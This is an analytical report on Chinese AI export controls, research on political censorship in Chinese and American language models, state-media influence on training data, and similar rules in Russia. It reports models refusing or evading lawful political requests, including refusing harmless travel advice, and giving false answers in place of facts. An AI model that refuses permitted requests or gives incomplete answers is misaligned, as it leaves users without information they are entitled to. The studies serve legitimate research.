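A group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed a system of this kind in May. Basic open-source tools would need a simple filing, more advanced technology would need security reviews, and the most sensitive models would be barred from public release or restricted to domestic use.

The ministry's draft list of export controls, published on 16 October 2026, was milder than the summer talks suggested. It covers 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. It excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so a customer in Berlin could keep using a Chinese chatbot. The controls apply when a company transfers the technology itself or deploys a restricted model on servers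 overseas. They don't cover technology already in the public domain, and the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

China's draft rules would ban the export of models trained on its "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would also cover agents that serve national defence, core government affairs and key information infrastructure.

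Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. Final rules were to follow a consultation that closed on 15 November. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, but people abroad were using DeepSeek's models long before that. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the approval applies to open release and licensing overseas. Officials have good reason to check at that stage because they cannot recall an open-weight model once foreigners have downloaded it.

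Chinese users' data can also leave the country through the companies that serve them. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese labs of passing customers' requests to Claude to harvest its answers. The campaigns involved roughly 190 million exchanges, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of them, Moonshot for about 23 million, and DeepSeek for more than 12 million within 14 days in July.

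The CAC summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that the regulator is investigating whether sensitive user data reached Anthropic. Alibaba's campaign was much larger but is not the focus, apparently because the examples in Anthropic's report pointed to the other two. By 22 September, the CAC had not decided on any penalty, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly.

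Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its account should be read with some caution. If the account is accurate, some users of a Chinese service were unknowingly sending their questions to an American model. The filing procedure would not necessarily catch this, because officials test the model a company shows them, and the company can later send its customers' questions to another one.

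## Whether control of models works, and what it adds to state power

The CAC's filing list shows which chatbots passed the official tests, but not how they answer political questions. To find out, researchers have asked Chinese and foreign models the same questions and compared the answers. Chinese models generally censor more, though some censor far less than others.

### How Chinese models answer

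Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating most of them in 100 separate conversations. The topics came from events censored on Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had singled out for blocking. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (versions of GPT and Llama). Seven dated from 2023 and two from 2025, so the results describe old models.

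BaiChuan refused 60 percent of questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. The gap in accuracy was smaller. Between 8 and 22 percent of the Chinese models' answers missed the essential facts completely, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Some of these errors may be ordinary hallucinations rather than censorship.

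The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language mattered less than the country a model came from. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology probably doesn't explain it. ChatGLM, the most open of the Chinese models, came out before the Interim Measures took effect, which suggests the rules made a difference. But Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its openness, and that their study cannot prove what caused the censorship.

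Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models and found a less certain difference between the two countries' models. They gave four Chinese and four American models 58 harmful political requests, each matched with a non-political request of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of all the ways to divide the eight models into two groups gave a difference at least that large, and the difference vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The political requests sought help with things like rigging an election or planning a coup, which a cautious model from any country might refuse, so the comparison gives little evidence about censorship of subjects such as Tiananmen.

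In a second, more informative experiment, the same team wrote lawful, peaceful requests of the kind an ordinary citizen might make, then changed only the place names and the name of the government. The Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China and 24 percent of the same requests about other countries. The American models refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none of the others. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but suggested official channels instead when the petition was in China.

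The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse to help organise people (60 percent) than to help express an opinion (33 percent), even when the organisers supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, and refused 42 percent of requests that involved criticising a government but not organising anyone.

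Those results come from requests in English. In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was about 20 points instead of 62, partly because the models evaded more questions without openly refusing. Evasions made up 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English, so counting only refusals would miss much of the censorship that Chinese users encounter.

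In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Quelle, Bright and colleagues asked 19 models to write social media posts promoting 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the army's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. They compared the results with those for 50 harmless political claims. The table shows the share of answers that repeated the claim without weakening it, for the four Chinese models and two American ones.

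| Model | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2, made by the Chinese start-up Z.ai, showed a smaller drop than GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the Interim Measures apply only in mainland China, a company may give customers elsewhere a less restricted version. That could explain GLM's result, but Quelle and colleagues did not test Z.ai's domestic chatbot. Pan and Xu also ran their main test through programming interfaces, and found further controls when they tried the consumer products by hand. Ernie Bot, for example, sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history.

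Control of the models is therefore real but uneven, and even DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote some of the critical posts. It may still be effective. If Roberts is right that small inconveniences stop most people from looking further, a model that usually refuses will keep most of its users from learning much.

### Company choices and censored data

Some of this censorship is clearly deliberate. When Quelle and colleagues sent 200 requests about China to Kimi K3, Moonshot's own filter blocked 55 of them before the model could answer. Pan and Xu cite the CAC's report on its 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, which said BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and two other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

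But a model can favour the Chinese government without its developer intending it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, with newspaper articles that the government had scripted and articles from an official study app. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with this state media material, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of them by blocking those sites.

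The researchers then tested how such text affects a model by further training Llama 2, an American open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. After 64,000 articles, it called China a democracy, whereas the original model had called it an autocracy.

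Commercial American models show signs of the same influence. Given the start of distinctive phrases from state media, versions of GPT and Claude completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese and English answers about equally often. Across 37 countries with a national language spoken mainly there, Waight and colleagues found that the less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government in that language compared with English.

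These findings do not establish how much state media has shaped any commercial model, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data. Chinese writing might also be more favourable to the government for other reasons. In the Llama experiment, ordinary Chinese web text moved the model in the same direction, though less strongly. That text comes largely from a censored internet, so the state's influence is difficult to separate from what people would have written anyway.

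Training data seem to explain the tone of answers better than they explain refusals. The GPT models were evidently trained on Chinese state media, yet they refused almost none of Pan and Xu's questions. The Chinese models refused far more often, probably because of later training and filters, which their developers control.

American developers' choices can also restrict criticism of foreign governments. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test of ten models, nearly all American, by the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta. The models refused an average of 34 percent of requests for political criticism in five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 percent in five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five requested protest flyers about Donald Trump and none of the five about Xi Jinping. The researchers ran the test from Australia,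 where Chinese speech law does not apply. Some refusals of political requests about China therefore have nothing to do with the CAC.

### The cost to capability

Many observers expected censorship to hold Chinese AI back. In early 2023, shortly after Baidu presented Ernie Bot in a pre-recorded video, Matt Sheehan told The Wire China that he expected a "fundamental trade off between usefulness and control over content." To prevent forbidden answers, developers would have to make their chatbots more cautious, and Chinese regulators seemed unlikely to forgive the mistakes that Western regulators overlooked.

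Three years later, Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, argued that China had largely caught up with the United States under the world's most burdensome AI rules. He acknowledged that the rules made some companies wait months for permission to launch and led others to give up generative AI for industrial uses. But he thought researchers, capital and computing power mattered far more than regulation. He also credited China's habit of issuing narrow rules and revising them quickly, and said years of meetings with companies had made the regulators more competent.

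Sheehan claims only that regulation and progress are compatible, not that regulation caused the progress. The record supports this, but it cannot show that the rules did little to hold back Chinese AI, because nobody knows how the field would have developed without them or what the companies that left would have built. He also notes that American companies regained some of their lead over the past year, which he attributes to their greater capital and computing power. China's rules might have contributed too, but comparing the two countries cannot separate these causes.

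The rules may have hindered AI development less because they exempt research, which lets a laboratory build a powerful model before it worries about political answers. If the American accusations of large-scale distillation are correct, Chinese developers have also improved their models partly by training them on the outputs of models built under looser rules. The same controls might hinder development more in a country without access to such models.

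Censorship also affects some uses much more than others. A model can refuse to discuss Tiananmen and still write excellent software, so progress in coding or mathematics is weak evidence against the trade-off Sheehan described in 2023. The damage should appear in answers about history, politics and current events, where the tests found it. Censorship can also affect harmless subjects. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

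### What control of models adds to state power

A blocked website produces an error, and a user who suspects censorship at least knows something is missing. A chatbot can replace the missing information with a fluent answer that is incomplete or false. Pan and Xu argue that this makes censorship harder to notice, especially for people who ask because they know little about the subject. Chatbot censorship is also harder for outsiders to measure. Researchers can find and count deleted posts, but Liu and colleagues point out that only the user who receives a refusal sees it. Chatbots also help people write, translate and plan, so a restriction can interfere with drafting a petition as well as publishing it.

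AI can also make older kinds of censorship more efficient. The Wire China mentions a leaked keyword list with more than 35,000 terms related to Xi Jinping alone, but users can avoid such lists with new nicknames and indirect language. A language model can judge a post by its meaning, even if the post contains no forbidden words. In March 2025, the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a model designed to flag sensitive content, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. Nobody has established who built the system or whether it was ever used, so the leak is better evidence that someone intended to censor this way than that the method works.

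Skeptics can argue that models add less power than this because most of the censorship in these tests was visible. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of Pan and Xu's questions, while 22 percent of its answers were completely wrong, and the GPT models had error rates of up to 10 percent without any Chinese censor. A user who is refused learns that the subject is sensitive and can try a foreign model through a relay service. But few may do so, since Chen and Yang found that students rarely read foreign news even with free access. None of the model tests measured what users came to believe, so the effect of false answers on public opinion is unknown.

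*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI may leave authoritarian leaders worse informed. Such leaders lack the corrections that elections and a free press provide, and may hope that AI can tell them what the public thinks. But the AI learns from people who are afraid to speak honestly and from state-controlled media. It then presents the government's own assumptions as objective findings, and leaders who act on them repeat their mistakes with more confidence.

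The findings on training data make this plausible. An official who asked a model about public attitudes to the leadership might get back some of the Party's own phrases. Liu and colleagues add that authoritarian governments often tolerate some criticism because it reveals grievances and corrupt officials. A model that refuses to help people write even mild criticism may deprive the government of that information.

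Those who expect AI to strengthen the state can answer that a ministry could run an internal model without the public restrictions. The company also still receives the questions its model refuses to answer, and people may tell a chatbot things they would never post online, so the state could get a more honest picture of their views than it does from social media. Farrell, Newman and Wallace's argument still has some force, because an unrestricted model would depend on what frightened people had written, and users would become more careful once they learned that officials read their questions.

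Both views can be true, because a government can get better at limiting what its citizens learn and organise while understanding those citizens less well. The tests of Chinese models are direct evidence of the first effect, at least in what the models will say and do. The case for the second is mostly theoretical, because outsiders cannot observe how Chinese leaders use AI in their decisions.

### Chinese models and rules abroad

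The Great Firewall affects people who use the internet in China, but a Chinese open-weight model's training can affect users anywhere. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* reports that developers around the world have turned to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, say that copies of Chinese models still reflect officially approved training data even after researchers remove the basic filters.

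Chinese models have spread to Russia. *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) reports that the technology company Yandex built one of its main models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, and that T-Bank and the telecoms group MTS also build on Qwen. Sber, the state-controlled bank, says it trains its own model from scratch, but its engineers modelled the design on DeepSeek's. Building on a model's weights might carry over its refusals, while copying its design does not. The paper does not report any test of whether the Russian versions of Qwen kept Chinese restrictions. GLM 5.2's results are another reason not to assume that every exported Chinese model censors heavily.

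Wong and Fedasiuk also expect China's rules to spread through international standards bodies, agreements with other governments, and sales of infrastructure. Some of the steps they describe have already happened. In 2025, Chinese authorities submitted 505 proposals to two international standards organisations, many of them on AI and the internet. That September, China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed to launch an AI safety network. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia. Since 2017, Chinese companies have made investments or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries.

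Wong and Fedasiuk predict that governments which buy Chinese equipment and take Chinese advice may adopt Chinese rules for convenience, and that American companies would then have to censor their models or leave those markets. They name no government that has adopted China's political tests or its checks on training data. Agreements to develop joint standards are poor evidence on their own that censorship is spreading, because the standards could cover something uncontroversial, such as technical compatibility.

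The closest documented parallel is Russia's new AI law, which President Vladimir Putin signed in July 2026. It creates two categories of approved models, "sovereign" and "national", whose developers can receive state support. Officials must assess whether these models conform to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Under a proposed procedure, accredited laboratories would question each model and try to get around its safeguards, and the digital ministry would make the final decision. The procedure closely resembles the Chinese filing process, but the Russian government had not adopted it by early October. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) says the requirements for approved models do not begin until March 2027, and that existing systems can have until September 2032 if they process and store their data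 in Russia.

The resemblance does not show that Russia copied China. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe the law as part of Russia's own decades-long effort to control its networks and data. Developers' reasons for complying also differ. Russian developers accept the assessment in return for state support and possibly protected markets, while a Chinese company cannot offer a chatbot to the public without a filing number. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) reports that Russia also hopes to export its approach, so China may not be the only source of such rules.

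Russia also has much less control over which models its people use. On 2 December 2026 the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told a congress of political consultants that the state urgently needed to build its preferred ideology into AI. According to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), he estimated that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models.
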